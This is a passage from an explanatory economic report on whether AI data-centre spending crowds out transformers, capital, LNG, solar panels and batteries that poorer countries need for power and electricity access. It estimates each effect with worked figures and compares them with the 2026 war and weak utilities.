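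Indian manufacturers also export transformers, but these were not among the country's largest electrical exports in 2024, according to McKinsey's *Wired for growth*. Under a recent export order, the manufacturer TARIL will supply five transformers for $16.3 million by mid-2027, according to Power Peak Digest's *TARIL secures USD 16.26 million export transformer order* (2026). Orders of this size take little from the home market, where POWERGRID alone has more than 3,500 transformers and reactors. Indian utilities can still place large orders. In June 2025, POWERGRID gave the manufacturer CG the largest domestic transformer order in CG's history, for delivery over 18 to 36 months, T&D India reported.

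### Are data centres crowding out buyers of large transformers?

The first of the four conditions for crowding out is that both buyers want the same item, and large transformers only partly meet it. A transformer for an American data centre differs in frequency, and often in voltage, from one for an Indian substation. But one factory could build either, using the same steel and test hall.

Transformer manufacturers can expand faster than turbine makers, so supply stays fixed for a shorter time. Atlanta Electricals, an Indian company, raised its yearly capacity from about 16,000 to 62,000 MVA in roughly 18 months, Mercom India reported. Hitachi Energy has invested $1.5 billion in transformer manufacturing, according to pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026). But other shortages limit how much new factories can produce. Atlanta's chairman, Niral Patel, said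 insulation and bushings (the insulated sleeves that carry current through a transformer's tank) were also taking longer to arrive. He expects the gap between supply and demand in India to take seven to ten years to narrow.

POWERGRID had money and projects and was asking for bids, so it clearly could have bought more transformers. Many African utilities have neither the money nor an approved line to build. Advanced economies and China account for about 80% of world investment in transmission, according to the IEA, so most poorer countries buy very little of this equipment. Shorter waits would do little for them until they can finance substations.

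Alternating-current grids have no substitute for large transformers, but buyers can often get them from Chinese manufacturers. India's own rules prevented much of this until 2026. AI has probably made large transformers somewhat more expensive and slower to arrive in India. But data centres make up about 7% of the world market, so they have probably had less effect there than the country's renewables boom and procurement rules. This could change by 2030 if data centres' demand doubles as expected and factories don't keep up.

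### Small transformers and first-time connections

Village transformers meet the four conditions much less well. Data centres buy few of them, many factories can make more within months, and buyers can choose between many suppliers. Data centres do compete for the steel, copper and skilled workers needed to make these transformers, but they are one buyer among many. Copper also goes into buildings, cars and appliances, so AI's effect on its price is probably small.

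Access programmes have kept growing through the shortage. Mission 300, a plan led by the World Bank and the African Development Bank to connect 300 million Africans by 2030, reached 50 million people in two years, according to Energy Connects' *World Bank Plan Electrifies 50 Million Africans in Two Years*. Some of these connections didn't need a new transformer, because the households received solar kits or live near transformers with spare capacity. Still, a severe shortage of small transformers would have made that pace hard to achieve.

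Rwanda is buying transformers for its part of the programme through a framework contract, which sets prices and terms once and lets the utility order as needed. The invitation to bid, the World Bank's *Rwanda* (2026), appeared in April 2026. Higher bid prices from one tender to the next, or a tender with no valid bids, would be good evidence that the shortage was hurting access to electricity. The invitation can't show either, because it was issued before any bids came in.

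Some access projects also need larger equipment, which makes them more likely to face long waits. In Tajikistan, for example, the power company Pamir Energy sought equipment for a 110,000-volt substation through the World Bank's *Rural Electrification Project* (2026).

For most households, the main effect is on cost. Suppose a village transformer serves 100 homes and its price has doubled from $2,500 to $5,000. The increase adds $25 to each connection, or about 3% if a connection costs $800. If all the equipment together makes up half of that $800 and has doubled in price, a connection now costs $1,200, and a fixed budget reaches a third fewer homes. That would be a serious loss, but general inflation, other buyers' demand and metal prices would cause most of it, and AI a small part.

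Poorer countries can recover some of the extra cost by using standard designs and buying jointly. The World Bank's *Aggregation in Procurement Fact Sheet* describes shared bidding documents and pooled tenders for several borrowers. Village transformers suit this approach because a 0.1 MVA unit for Rwanda can be almost identical to one for Uganda.

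## Does AI investment leave less money for power in poorer countries?

AI investment probably leaves a little less money for power in poorer countries, so far mainly in middle-income countries that borrow from international investors. AI companies now sell enough bonds to compete with governments for lenders, and borrowing costs in emerging markets rose sharply in the second half of 2026. But conflict, costly oil and higher central-bank rates also pushed up those costs, and power investment in most poorer countries was low long before the AI boom.

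The competition for capital matters most to growing industrial economies, because their governments and power companies borrow at market rates. Programmes that connect households to electricity for the first time depend more on grants and cheap public loans.

### What AI companies spend and borrow

The rating agency Moody's expects six American companies to spend about $800 billion on data centres, computers and other long-lasting assets in 2026, and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026). The six are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. The research firm TrendForce forecasts $957 billion for 2026 across nine companies, four of them Chinese, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Both totals include some spending largely unrelated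 to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft kept raising their combined investment plans for 2026, from about $640 billion in January to $735–750 billion by July, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX*. The IEA found that five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas.

Until recently, these companies paid for most of this from their own income. In January 2026, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) predicted that they would have to rely more on debt. Moody's figures show that the six companies generated $644 billion after dividends in the year to June, $156 billion less than they plan to spend in 2026. The five largest also had about $2.8 trillion of spending commitments on top of their debts, including $1 trillion of data-centre leases that hadn't yet begun.

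AI firms raised $243 billion from bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023, according to *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The 2025 total was about 8% of what all non-financial companies raised from bonds. Cloud companies and data-centre developers sold almost $368 billion of bonds in the first ten months of 2026, more than six times as much as a year earlier, according to Bloomberg data in *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录* (Dong, 2026). The two counts must cover different groups of companies, because the second implies sales of at most about $61 billion in the first ten months of 2025.

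The $368 billion was 5.6% of the $6.61 trillion that governments, banks and companies raised over those ten months. Even that may overstate AI's share of world borrowing, because the data probably leave out most of the bonds that governments sell at auction. Amazon ranks fourth among all bond issuers in the data, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy, but the United States government would easily outrank all of them in a full count.

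### What electricity access and grids cost

The six American companies spend as much in a week as the roughly $15 billion a year that would connect everyone in Africa.

The largest access programme is Mission 300. In January 2025 the World Bank and the African Development Bank planned to put $48 billion into it, and other public lenders offered several billion more. Spread over 300 million people, the $48 billion is $160 each, or $800 for a household of five. That might pay for a connection, but the programme also has to fund power stations and larger lines, so it needs money from governments and private investors too.

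Mission 300 connected about 25 million people a year in its first two years. It would have to connect about 60 million a year to meet its target by the end of 2030.

Growing industrial economies need far larger sums for their grids. The world invested about $140 billion in transmission in 2023, according to the IEA. Advanced economies and China account for about 80% of this spending, so about $28 billion went to all other countries, which have roughly two-thirds of the world's people.

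AI's larger budget doesn't by itself show that electrification gets less money as a result. Lenders and donors could easily fund household access to electricity during an AI boom if they chose to.

### Could AI raise interest rates everywhere?

When companies want to invest more, they compete for the world's savings. Interest rates then rise until people save more or other borrowers borrow less. Dong reported that Johanna Chua, an economist at Citi, said in October 2026 that AI was putting upward pressure on the neutral interest rate, the rate that neither stimulates nor slows an economy.

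Hyperscalers' capital spending rose from $154 billion in 2023 to $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The world saves and invests roughly $30 trillion a year. If extra saving covered half of the $623 billion increase, the other half would displace about $310 billion of other investment, or about 1% of the world total. A country that would have invested $10 billion a year in power would then invest about $100 million less.

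Poorer countries might lose more than the average. Capital flows to emerging markets respond about four times as strongly to geopolitical risk as flows to advanced economies do, according to research cited in *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (Toledo and Montes-Rojas, 2026). If AI's effect on poorer countries were also four times the average, their power investment would fall by 4%. Both the even split and the factor of four are guesses, but AI would be the main reason for low investment only under much more extreme assumptions.

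Interest rates have risen for other reasons too. In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, the IMF economists Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) attribute higher government bond yields (the return investors demand) to energy-driven inflation, worries about budgets and, in some countries, stronger growth. Axios describes AI borrowing as one of many pressures on American government borrowing costs, but puts more weight on the government's own debts. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) says the pressure on governments is strongest in the United States.

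The biggest recent jump in dollar interest rates also came before the AI boom. America's central bank raised its main rate from near zero to over 5% between March 2022 and July 2023 to fight inflation. Hyperscalers' spending fell slightly from 2022 to 2023.

### Are investors choosing AI bonds over emerging markets?

Any large new supply of debt can also, in theory, draw investors' money away from existing kinds of debt, although many frictions limit this, according to MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields*. Some American data-centre developers have offered yields of up to 7.2% on investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe. A power company in a riskier country would probably have to offer more to attract the same lender.

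*美国银行策略师称AI基建债务融资热潮令科技巨头与政府争资* (金融界, 2026) reports that Bank of America strategists argue this competition is raising developing countries' borrowing costs. Average yields on emerging markets' dollar bonds rose by almost one percentage point in the second half of 2026. Between July 1 and mid-October, emerging-market governments sold $45 billion of bonds abroad, half as much as a year earlier. Amazon and Alphabet alone sold about $70 billion in the second half. The IMF also warned in October that AI companies were competing with governments for investors. It said hyperscalers' share of investment-grade bond sales had risen from less than 1% in 2024 to 10%.

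Governments with investment-grade ratings cut their bond sales by 56%, to $29 billion, which implies sales of about $66 billion a year earlier. Riskier governments cut theirs by 36%, from about $25 billion to $16 billion. Competition from AI could explain the larger fall among safer governments, because most hyperscaler bonds are also investment-grade and appeal to the same buyers. But safer governments also find it easier to postpone a sale or borrow at home when rates are high.

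Emerging-market yields were last this high in April 2025, according to Sina Finance's *AI巨头发债虹吸全球资本* (2026). AI companies were borrowing much less then, so other shocks can push yields just as high. Bank of America's strategists also acknowledge that geopolitical tension, oil prices and central-bank rates affect yields.

Total capital flows to emerging markets had held up well until then. Foreigners put in about $1.18 trillion in 2025, well above past averages, according to DT Next's *Capital shifts*, even though AI firms' bond sales had tripled in two years. It reported a forecast of $1.13 trillion for 2026, a fall of 4%. However, much of the 2025 money came from banks, official lenders and other sources that may not last, and little of it may have reached power companies.

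A slump in AI could hurt these borrowers as well. Since the global financial crisis, emerging markets have relied more on foreign buyers of bonds and shares and less on banks, according to the IMF's *Capital Flows to Emerging Markets* (2026). These investors have put in close to $4 trillion but tend to withdraw quickly when markets fall (Cyprus Mail, 2026). In October 2026 a sell-off in CoreWeave's bonds spread through the wider credit market. A larger sell-off might at first make it harder for an Indonesian or Brazilian utility to borrow, even if it later freed up capital.

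### Are engineers and developers leaving for richer clients?

A power project also needs companies that can design it, arrange its loans and manage its construction. Data centres need many of the same skills, and their owners can pay more for speed. It is hard to tell how many companies have switched to data centre work, because companies rarely announce that they have stopped bidding in poorer countries.

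Some power companies sold businesses in poorer countries well before the AI boom. AES, an American company, sold its business in Cameroon in 2014 and its main Philippine plant in 2018. It now sells much of its new renewable power to technology companies, but it left those businesses years before data centres became such large customers. Someone comparing only its projects in 2010 and 2026 could wrongly conclude that AI had drawn it away.

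Chinese contractors build many of Africa's large power stations and transmission lines. Political barriers largely keep them out of the American power industry, so American data centres don't draw them away. Local contractors usually build village networks. Competition from data centres therefore matters most for large, complex plants in countries that depend on Western or Japanese developers and on the banks and lawyers who specialise in such projects.

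### Does foreign investment go to data centres instead of power?

In January 2026 UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) estimated that data centres accounted for over $270 billion of the new foreign investment projects announced in 2025, more than a fifth of their total value. France, the United States and South Korea attracted the most, but Brazil, India, Thailand and Malaysia also drew large projects. Companies don't build every project they announce, so actual investment will be lower.

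UNCTAD had earlier reported that international investment in renewable energy in developing countries, among which it counts China, fell by 31% in 2024. These figures are consistent with a shift of money from power to data centres, but high interest rates would also have hurt solar and wind projects, which need most of their money upfront.

Much of the money for data centres would never have gone to public power supplies. If Microsoft cancelled a data centre in India, it would be very unlikely to build a power station for Indian homes instead. But infrastructure funds and some local conglomerates do choose between data centres and power projects. India's Adani Group, for example, builds both, and a limit on its borrowing could force it to delay one to pay for the other.

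Data centres can also attract investment in power. A solar developer with a long-term contract to supply a large cloud company can borrow more cheaply than one that relies on sales to a struggling utility. Technology companies signed around 40% of the world's corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to the IEA. These contracts provide more power for other users in a poorer country only if the developer builds there and produces more than the data centre uses.

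### What the research has measured

Several central banks and academics have studied AI investment, but none of the work described here isolates its effect on capital for poorer countries.

The BIS bulletin comes closest to a test. Aldasoro and colleagues sorted 32 economies by how well prepared they were for AI in 2023. Total investment was higher in the better-prepared group, and they take this as a sign that business investment had not displaced housing or public projects. But only eight of the economies were emerging markets, and the comparison can't rule out competition between countries. If AI drew capital from less-prepared countries to better-prepared ones, investment would also be higher in the better-prepared group.

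Toledo and Montes-Rojas model the effects of political tension that makes it costly to invest across borders. In their model, countries that lag in AI lose most because they depend on foreign capital and technology. They estimate the harm from political division, so their results can't show how much Amazon's borrowing costs a power company in Kenya.

Other central-bank research focuses on rich countries. A February 2026 study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, cited by MSCI, examines AI debt and American interest rates. The European Central Bank has asked whether hyperscalers crowd out other companies that borrow in euros.

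Researchers could isolate the effect better by studying emerging-market yields in the hours after an unexpectedly large hyperscaler bond sale. If yields jumped on days with no other important news, AI borrowing would be the likely cause. Researchers could then check whether yields stayed higher for months, since only a lasting rise would affect many power projects.

### Why lenders avoid many utilities

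The main alternative explanation is that lenders have plenty of money but trust few power companies to repay it. World Bank president Ajay Banga said in October 2026 that the availability of capital in emerging markets was "not really an issue", according to EconoTimes' *World Bank's Banga Sees Less AI Funding Hesitation in Emerging Markets* (2026). He said the bank had mobilised $112 billion the previous year, about three times as much as three years earlier. But *Världsbankschefen* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that Banga accepted that AI was contributing to higher borrowing costs. His figures also cover far more than power, and the World Bank's guarantees make its projects safer than most.

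Many utilities lose money on the electricity they sell. Kojima and Trimble (2016), in the World Bank study *Making Power Affordable for Africa and Viable for Its Utilities*, examined 39 countries in sub-Saharan Africa and found that the power sector fully covered its costs only in Uganda and the Seychelles.

A utility might buy power at 9 cents per kWh, lose 20% of it to poor lines and theft, charge 12 cents per kWh and collect 90% of its bills. It would then receive 0.8 × 0.9 × 12 = 8.6 cents for each kWh it buys, losing money even before it pays its staff and lenders. If it lost only 12% of its power and collected 97% of its bills, it would receive 10.2 cents, a gain of 1.6 cents. Reducing the cost of capital from 12% to 11% would save only about 0.16 cents per kWh on a gas plant costing $1,000 per kW.

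This utility would lose even more by connecting poor households. A home using 500 kWh a year would bring in $54, but its power would cost $56. That would leave nothing to repay the $800 connection cost, even with an interest-free loan. Such connections need grants or higher charges for other customers, no matter how much the world saves.

A falling currency can also add far more to the cost of a dollar loan than a rise in interest rates. The price of a dollar in Nigeria rose from about 460 naira in mid-2023 to about 1,500 a year later. A power company with income in naira and debts in dollars then needed more than three times as many naira for each payment. Lenders protect themselves by asking for government guarantees or payments in dollars. Governments often refuse these terms or dispute them later, as Kenya has with guaranteed payments to power producers.

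Governments have less money to fill the gap. Debt payments take 14% of developing countries' government revenue, double the share of a decade ago, and official aid is falling, according to 中财网's *IMF世行会议未能解答发展中国家债务AI难题* (2026). In early 2025 the United States dismantled the agency that ran Power Africa, its programme to expand electricity supply on the continent, a political decision that directly affected first-time connections. The October 2026 meetings of the IMF and World Bank ended without new initiatives for these countries, according to Gulf Times' *IMF/World Bank meetings leave developing countries with more questions than answers* (2026).

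### Do the dates fit?

The IEA's access figures and Vanguard's spending series do not show progress on electricity access slowing as AI spending grew, which suggests that AI spending is not the main obstacle to access.

| Year | Hyperscalers' capital spending ($ billion) | Change in number of people without electricity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 to 2019 | Under 100 a year | Down 65 million a year |
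| 2022 | 159 | Up slightly |
| 2024 | 241 | Down 11 million |
| 2025 | 416 | Down 15 million |

Progress on electrification stopped in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT's launch that November, and resumed while AI spending rose sharply. Governments in sub-Saharan Africa also sold almost no international bonds between the spring of 2022 and January 2024, when Ivory Coast returned to the market. AI firms borrowed little in those years, and their bond sales grew quickly after African governments had begun to borrow again.

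Timing is less useful for judging the effect on industrial economies, because large power plants that fail to get loans now wouldn't have opened for years. Weak utilities and unreliable contracts also explain years of low investment better than they explain the sudden fall in emerging-market bond sales in 2026. Lenders tend to drop their weakest borrowers first when interest rates rise, so AI investment could do more harm in countries that already have these problems.

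The coming year should provide better evidence. If oil prices and central-bank rates fall in 2027 and hyperscalers spend more than $1 trillion, but emerging-market governments still struggle to sell bonds, AI would become a much more likely cause of their difficulty. If those governments resume selling bonds while AI borrowing keeps growing, the war and inflation were probably the main causes.

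## Does AI demand make gas, solar panels and batteries dearer for poorer countries?

AI has probably had little effect so far on the prices of gas, solar panels and batteries. The 2026 war in the Middle East raised the price of LNG in Asia far more than American data centres are likely to by 2030. China can make many more solar panels and batteries than the world buys, and data centres need only a small share of them.

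Gas prices matter mainly to growing industrial economies, while solar panel and battery prices matter both to those economies and to households getting electricity for the first time.

### How American data centres could raise LNG prices in Asia

The United States exports more LNG than any other country. Its export plants buy gas at the domestic price, known as Henry Hub after a pipeline junction in Louisiana. If data centres burn more gas, that price rises, and the increase can affect foreign buyers in two ways.

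The first is through contracts. Under a typical American contract, the buyer pays 115% of the Henry Hub price, partly to cover the gas used in chilling, plus a fixed fee. A rise of $1 per million British thermal units (MMBtu) in the Henry Hub price therefore adds $1.15 to what the buyer pays. India has contracts of this kind, while Pakistan and Bangladesh buy mostly from Qatar at prices linked to oil. The campaign group Oil Change International, in *Pay Baby Pay*, expects more than half of the world's LNG contracts to be linked to Henry Hub by the mid-2030s.

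The second way AI demand could affect prices is through the number of cargoes for sale. A trader who has booked space at an export plant owes the fixed fee anyway, so exporting is worthwhile whenever the foreign price covers the gas and the shipping. The *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) from the EIA, the American government's energy statistics agency, forecast in November that the Henry Hub price would average $2.87. If shipping to Asia costs $2, the gas and shipping together cost 1.15 × 2.87 + 2, or about $5.30 per MMBtu. Asian buyers paid an average of $21.50 from March to October 2026. At that price, Henry Hub would have to reach about $17 before exporting became unprofitable. Until then the plants export as much as they can, and extra demand from data centres takes no cargoes away from Asia.

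That protection is weaker in an ordinary market. If LNG sells for $8 in Asia, exports become unprofitable once Henry Hub passes about $5.20. Wood Mackenzie expects the Henry Hub price to approach $5 by 2035, partly because of AI, according to World Oil's *Cheap Henry Hub gas era is ending* (2026). One analyst quoted in LDC Gas Forums' *Data centers to lift US gas demand but LNG looms larger* (2025) thought it might take a price of $7 to $8 for production to increase sharply. If so, American prices could rise enough to cut exports before drillers increased production.

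### How much gas is involved

The IEA forecast in 2025 that American data centres would use about 240 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, according to Gas Processing News' *U.S. LNG exporters could lose out as AI gas demand booms* (2025). If gas-fired plants supplied half of that increase and burned 7,000 British thermal units (Btu) per kWh, they would need about 2.2 billion cubic feet of gas a day, or 23 billion cubic metres (bcm) a year. The United States was due to export 17 billion cubic feet a day as LNG in 2026, according to LNG Industry's *US natural gas exports to grow nearly 30% by 2027*, so the plants would need the equivalent of 13% of those exports. If gas supplied all of the increase, the share would be 26%.

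LNG export plants put more pressure on American gas supplies than data centres do. Their exports were due to rise by 1.9 billion cubic feet a day in 2026, almost as much as data centres would add to demand in six years. In *U.S. natural gas outlook through 2030*, the consultancy ICF attributes nearly 60% of the growth in demand for American gas to LNG exports and 22% to power stations, including those that serve data centres.

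ICF expects the Henry Hub gas price to average $0.35 more than it did from 2019 to 2024. If data centres caused all of the power sector's 22% share of that increase, they would add about $0.08 to the price, or $0.09 under an American contract. The table compares this with the war's effect on a South Asian power station that burns 7,000 Btu per kWh.

| Cause | Rise in LNG price ($ per MMBtu) | Added fuel cost (cents per kWh) |
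| --- | --- | --- |
| American data centres by 2030 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| ICF's whole forecast rise | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| War, March to October 2026 | 9.60 | 6.7 |

Dividing a price rise among sources of demand in proportion to their growth is a crude method. Data centres' true effect could be several times larger than this estimate, but it would still be small compared with the war's.

### The shock from the war

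The war, which began at the end of February 2026, stopped most LNG exports from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. From March to October, the two countries loaded over 60 bcm less than a year earlier, according to IEA figures in EconoTimes' *IEA Forecasts 3% LNG Supply Drop as Gulf Disruption Delays Relief* (2026). Other producers replaced about two-thirds of this shortfall. Asian spot prices, paid for single cargoes outside long-term contracts, averaged $21.50, up 80%. They neared $30 in September, up from about $10 before the war, according to Gulf Times' *LNG demand in China, India and Pakistan expected to rebound* (2026).

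The net loss of about 20 bcm is close to the 23 bcm that data centres might burn in 2030. A sudden loss of that much traded LNG can evidently do great harm, but American data centres will add their demand over six years, and drillers can respond. New export plants worldwide are due to add more than 330 bcm of yearly capacity between 2025 and 2030, though the war will delay some of that relief. The IEA's *Gas Market Report, Q3-2026* (2026) put the LNG lost between 2026 and 2030 at 140 bcm. It assumed that the Strait of Hormuz would reopen in the third quarter, but it didn't.

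India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Thailand and Vietnam spent $7.4 billion on spot LNG in roughly the first six months of the war. Similar volumes under long-term contracts had cost about $3.1 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *A $9.4 billion fuel bill sees developing Asian nations sour on LNG* (2026). The IEA found that the shortage also cut fertiliser production in South Asia.

Pakistan and Bangladesh cut back on electricity, but India seems to have coped better. Wood Mackenzie's *South Asia LNG demand growth derailed* (2026) forecast in October that the region's LNG demand would fall by around 6 million tonnes in 2026, instead of growing by 2.7 million. A month later, webindia123's *Indias natural gas demand to decline 2% in 2026* (2026) reported that the IEA expected India's LNG imports to rise by 10%. India buys roughly 25 million tonnes a year, and Pakistan and Bangladesh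 buy about 14 million between them. Both forecasts could hold only if Pakistan and Bangladesh lost around 60% of their supply, so at least one forecast is probably wrong. LNG Industry's *Global LNG importers to spend US$39 billion more in 2026* (2026) reports that Rystad Energy, a consultancy, also expects Pakistan to cut its purchases more sharply than India.

Wholesale power prices in the United States were almost unchanged in the second quarter of 2026, while those in the European Union and Japan rose by more than 30%, the IEA reported. American gas export plants were already running close to full capacity, so they couldn't export much more in response to high foreign prices.

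European buyers are now outbidding Asia for liquefied natural gas (LNG). By December, Europe was paying its largest premium over Asia in four years, after starting the winter with record-low gas stocks, according to gCaptain's *US LNG Flowing to Europe as Premium Over Asia at Four-Year High* (2026).

### Data centres that run on imported gas

Data centres in Asia can affect LNG buyers more directly than those in America, because the power stations that supply them may burn LNG. Wood Mackenzie's *Data centre boom drive structural LNG demand in Southeast Asia* (2026) forecasts that data centres will drive LNG demand growth of 16% a year in Southeast Asia to 2035, but forecasts no such effect in India, where renewables dominate new supply.

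A 1 GW data centre that uses 7.4 TWh a year needs about 1 million tonnes of LNG a year to run entirely on gas. Seven would need about as much LNG as Bangladesh imports annually. A few large campuses in Malaysia and Thailand could therefore matter more to Bangladesh than many more in Texas, especially if another war makes cargoes scarce.

### Solar panels

China makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels, and a similar or larger share of the silicon, wafers and cells that go into them. By the end of 2024 the world's factories could make over 1,100 GW of panels a year, but buyers installed about 600 GW that year. Most of the spare capacity was in China. Panel prices halved in 2023 and fell further in 2024, and for much of 2025 Chinese makers sold panels for around 10 cents per watt, often at a loss.

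The Chinese government has since tried to end the price war by pressing manufacturers to cut output and, in April 2026, abolishing a 9% tax rebate on exported panels. If buyers bore the whole cost of losing the rebate, a panel priced at 10 cents per watt would rise by about a cent per watt, or $10 per kW. By comparison, a developer waiting for a gas turbine may face an increase of $1,400 per kW for the plant. Costlier silver also pushed panel prices up in early 2026, but neither the silver price nor China's measures had much to do with AI.

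Even if data centres moved heavily into solar power, they would use little of this manufacturing capacity. In a sunny place, a panel produces about 20% of what it would if it ran at full power all year. Meeting all 465 TWh of growth in data centres' electricity use to 2030 would therefore take about 265 GW of panels, or 53 GW a year, which is less than 5% of what the factories can make. The IEA expects the world's solar output to grow by around 600 TWh in 2026 alone. The United States has the most data centres, but its tariffs keep out most Chinese panels, which leaves those panels for other countries.

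### Batteries

China also makes more than three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries. World demand passed 1,000 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in 2024, mostly for electric cars, and factories could already make about three times that. The Straits Times reported that battery costs have fallen by more than 30% in four years. Ember, an energy think tank, estimated in late 2025 that a large grid battery outside China and the United States cost about $125 per kWh of storage, including installation.

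The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. That figure measures power, but factories sell batteries by how much energy they store. If these batteries could run at full power for two to four hours, they would store 40 to 100 GWh. Spread over five years, that's 8 to 20 GWh a year, at most 2% of world battery demand in 2024. The real share may be smaller, because many data-centre batteries only supply power for the minutes before a generator starts.

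Battery prices could still rise. The price of lithium more than doubled between mid-2025 and early 2026 as demand for cars and grid storage grew. China also cut its tax rebate on exported batteries from 9% to 6% in April 2026 and planned to end it in January 2027. Data centres add to the demand for grid storage, but drivers and utilities buy far more batteries.

AI could also make solar power dearer by raising interest rates, because most of a solar farm's costs come upfront. Under the assumptions in the cost comparison below, raising the cost of capital from 12% to 13% adds about 0.5 cents per kWh to the cost of solar power with batteries, while a $10 rise in the price of panels adds less than 0.1 cents.

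### The booms in Pakistan and Africa

Pakistan imported about 17 GW of solar panels in 2024, roughly twice as much as in 2023, according to Ember. That equals more than a third of the capacity of all the power stations on its national grid. Factories put the panels on their roofs, farmers use them to run irrigation pumps that used to burn diesel, and richer households use them to avoid high electricity bills. The grid already had spare generating capacity, so most buyers wanted cheaper or more reliable electricity rather than a first connection.

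If panels in Pakistan produce 17% of what they would at full power all year, 17 GW of them generate about 25 TWh a year. A gas plant would need 3.4 million tonnes of LNG to generate as much, worth $3.8 billion at the average spot price during the war. The panels cost only about $2 billion, though mounting, wiring and inverters add to that. Some of the solar power replaced diesel or other grid power instead of LNG, so the saving on gas was smaller.

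Most of this power is available only in daylight. Pakistan imported about 1.25 GWh of batteries in 2024, according to IEEFA, while 17 GW of panels generates about 69 GWh on an average day. Masood Nabi, who runs the state importer Pakistan LNG, told Reuters that solar power had helped the country cope with power cuts but that households and other sectors still wanted gas.

Ember found that African countries imported about 15 GW of solar panels from China in the year to June 2025, up 60%. South Africa had led an earlier boom during its severe power cuts of 2023. In the rest of the continent, imports nearly tripled in two years to about 11 GW, and 20 countries set records. Ember calculated that savings on diesel could cover the price of a panel in Nigeria in about six months. Customs data can't show how many of these panels were in use, or where.

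Those 15 GW of panels might generate 24 TWh a year, a third of what 720 million people would need for a modest supply at home. Probably few of the panels went to such people, because many rural households can't pay upfront as businesses and better-off families with unreliable grid power can. But solar home kits and village mini-grids use the same panels and cells, so the glut has also made it cheaper to get electricity for the first time.

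### What solar with batteries can replace

A home that uses 500 kWh a year needs a panel of about 400 watts and a battery that stores 1.5 kWh. Many workplaces need less storage. A mill or cold store that works mainly by day can take most of its power straight from the panels and use the grid for the rest.

Long cloudy periods are harder to cover with solar panels and batteries. If a factory draws 1 MW day and night, and its panels produce only a quarter of their usual output for three days, it would be short of about 54 MWh. Batteries to cover that would cost $6.8 million and might be needed only a few times a year. A 1 MW gas engine costs perhaps $0.8 million. Bangladesh and northern Vietnam have cloudy seasons that last much longer than three days, while the dry countries of the Sahel have fewer long cloudy periods.

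Heavy industry needs a steady power supply. If an aluminium smelter loses power for more than a few hours, the metal can solidify and wreck the plant. Hydropower can back up solar power in some countries, but the IEA warned about the 2026 El Niño, since these periodic warmings of the Pacific tend to reduce hydropower output in Latin America and Southeast Asia.

A grid also has to stay stable when a power station fails. A heavy spinning turbine slows only gradually, which gives other plants a few seconds to respond. Solar panels and batteries connect through inverters, which have no spinning mass. Newer inverters can imitate the effect of a turbine, or a utility can install large spinning machines that burn no fuel. Both work, but a utility with few engineers may struggle to design and run a grid that relies on them.

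Batteries can help lower power prices on a large grid, as they have in Australia. Wholesale prices there were about 45% lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, partly because batteries had reduced the need for gas plants at peak times, according to the IEA. However, Australia can borrow far more cheaply than most poorer countries.

### What the power costs

The table gives estimates for new plants over 20 years at a 12% cost of capital. The gas plant costs $2,400 per kW, runs at 60% of capacity and burns 5,400 Btu per kWh. The solar farm is in a sunny place and costs $700 per kW. Its batteries cost $125 per kWh, return 90% of the energy put in and charge fully once a day. The estimates exclude maintenance and land.

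| New supply | Cents per kWh |
| --- | --- |
| Solar, used as it is generated | 5.3 |
| Solar, with half delivered through batteries | 8.2 |
| Gas plant, LNG at $8 per MMBtu | 10.4 |
| Gas plant, LNG at $12 | 12.6 |
| Gas plant, LNG at $21.50 | 17.7 |

The $8 price is the middle of the range that the head of PetroChina's trading arm called normal in September. Solar with batteries is cheaper than gas even at that price, but a gas plant can also run through a cloudy week. In a cloudier country where panels average 15% of their maximum output instead of 20%, the cost of solar with batteries rises to about 10 cents, nearly the same as gas.

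A fairer comparison for a factory that runs day and night includes backup power. Suppose solar and batteries supply 80% of its power, with 60% of that passing through the batteries, and gas engines supply the rest. The average cost is about 9.4 cents with LNG at $8 and 11.5 cents at $21.50. A gas plant running at 90% of capacity would supply the same factory for 8.4 and 15.7 cents at the same LNG prices. Gas is slightly cheaper for round-the-clock power in a calm market, but its cost rises much more if another war pushes up LNG prices.

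### Diesel generators and gas engines

Data centres and African businesses usually buy different sizes of generator. A data centre keeps rows of 2 to 3 MW diesel generators for power cuts. The roughly 13 GW of data centres added in 2025 would have needed about 5,000 of these for full backup. A Nigerian shop uses a petrol generator of a few kilowatts, and a hotel or small factory uses a diesel one of a few hundred kilowatts. Many companies in China, India and elsewhere make these smaller machines.

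In 2019 the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, estimated that developing countries outside China had 350 to 500 GW of generators. Running costs are a bigger problem for their owners than the purchase price. A small generator burns about 0.3 litres of diesel per kWh, which costs 30 cents at $1 a litre. This expense explains why solar panels sell so well where the grid often fails.

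Competition is more likely over large gas engines. These are piston engines of roughly 1 to 20 MW that start within minutes and can work in groups. Textile mills in Bangladesh and Pakistan have used them for years, and the engines also suit isolated towns and mines. American data-centre developers have turned to them because turbines are scarce. In 2025 one developer chose Caterpillar engines for a planned 4 GW campus in Utah.

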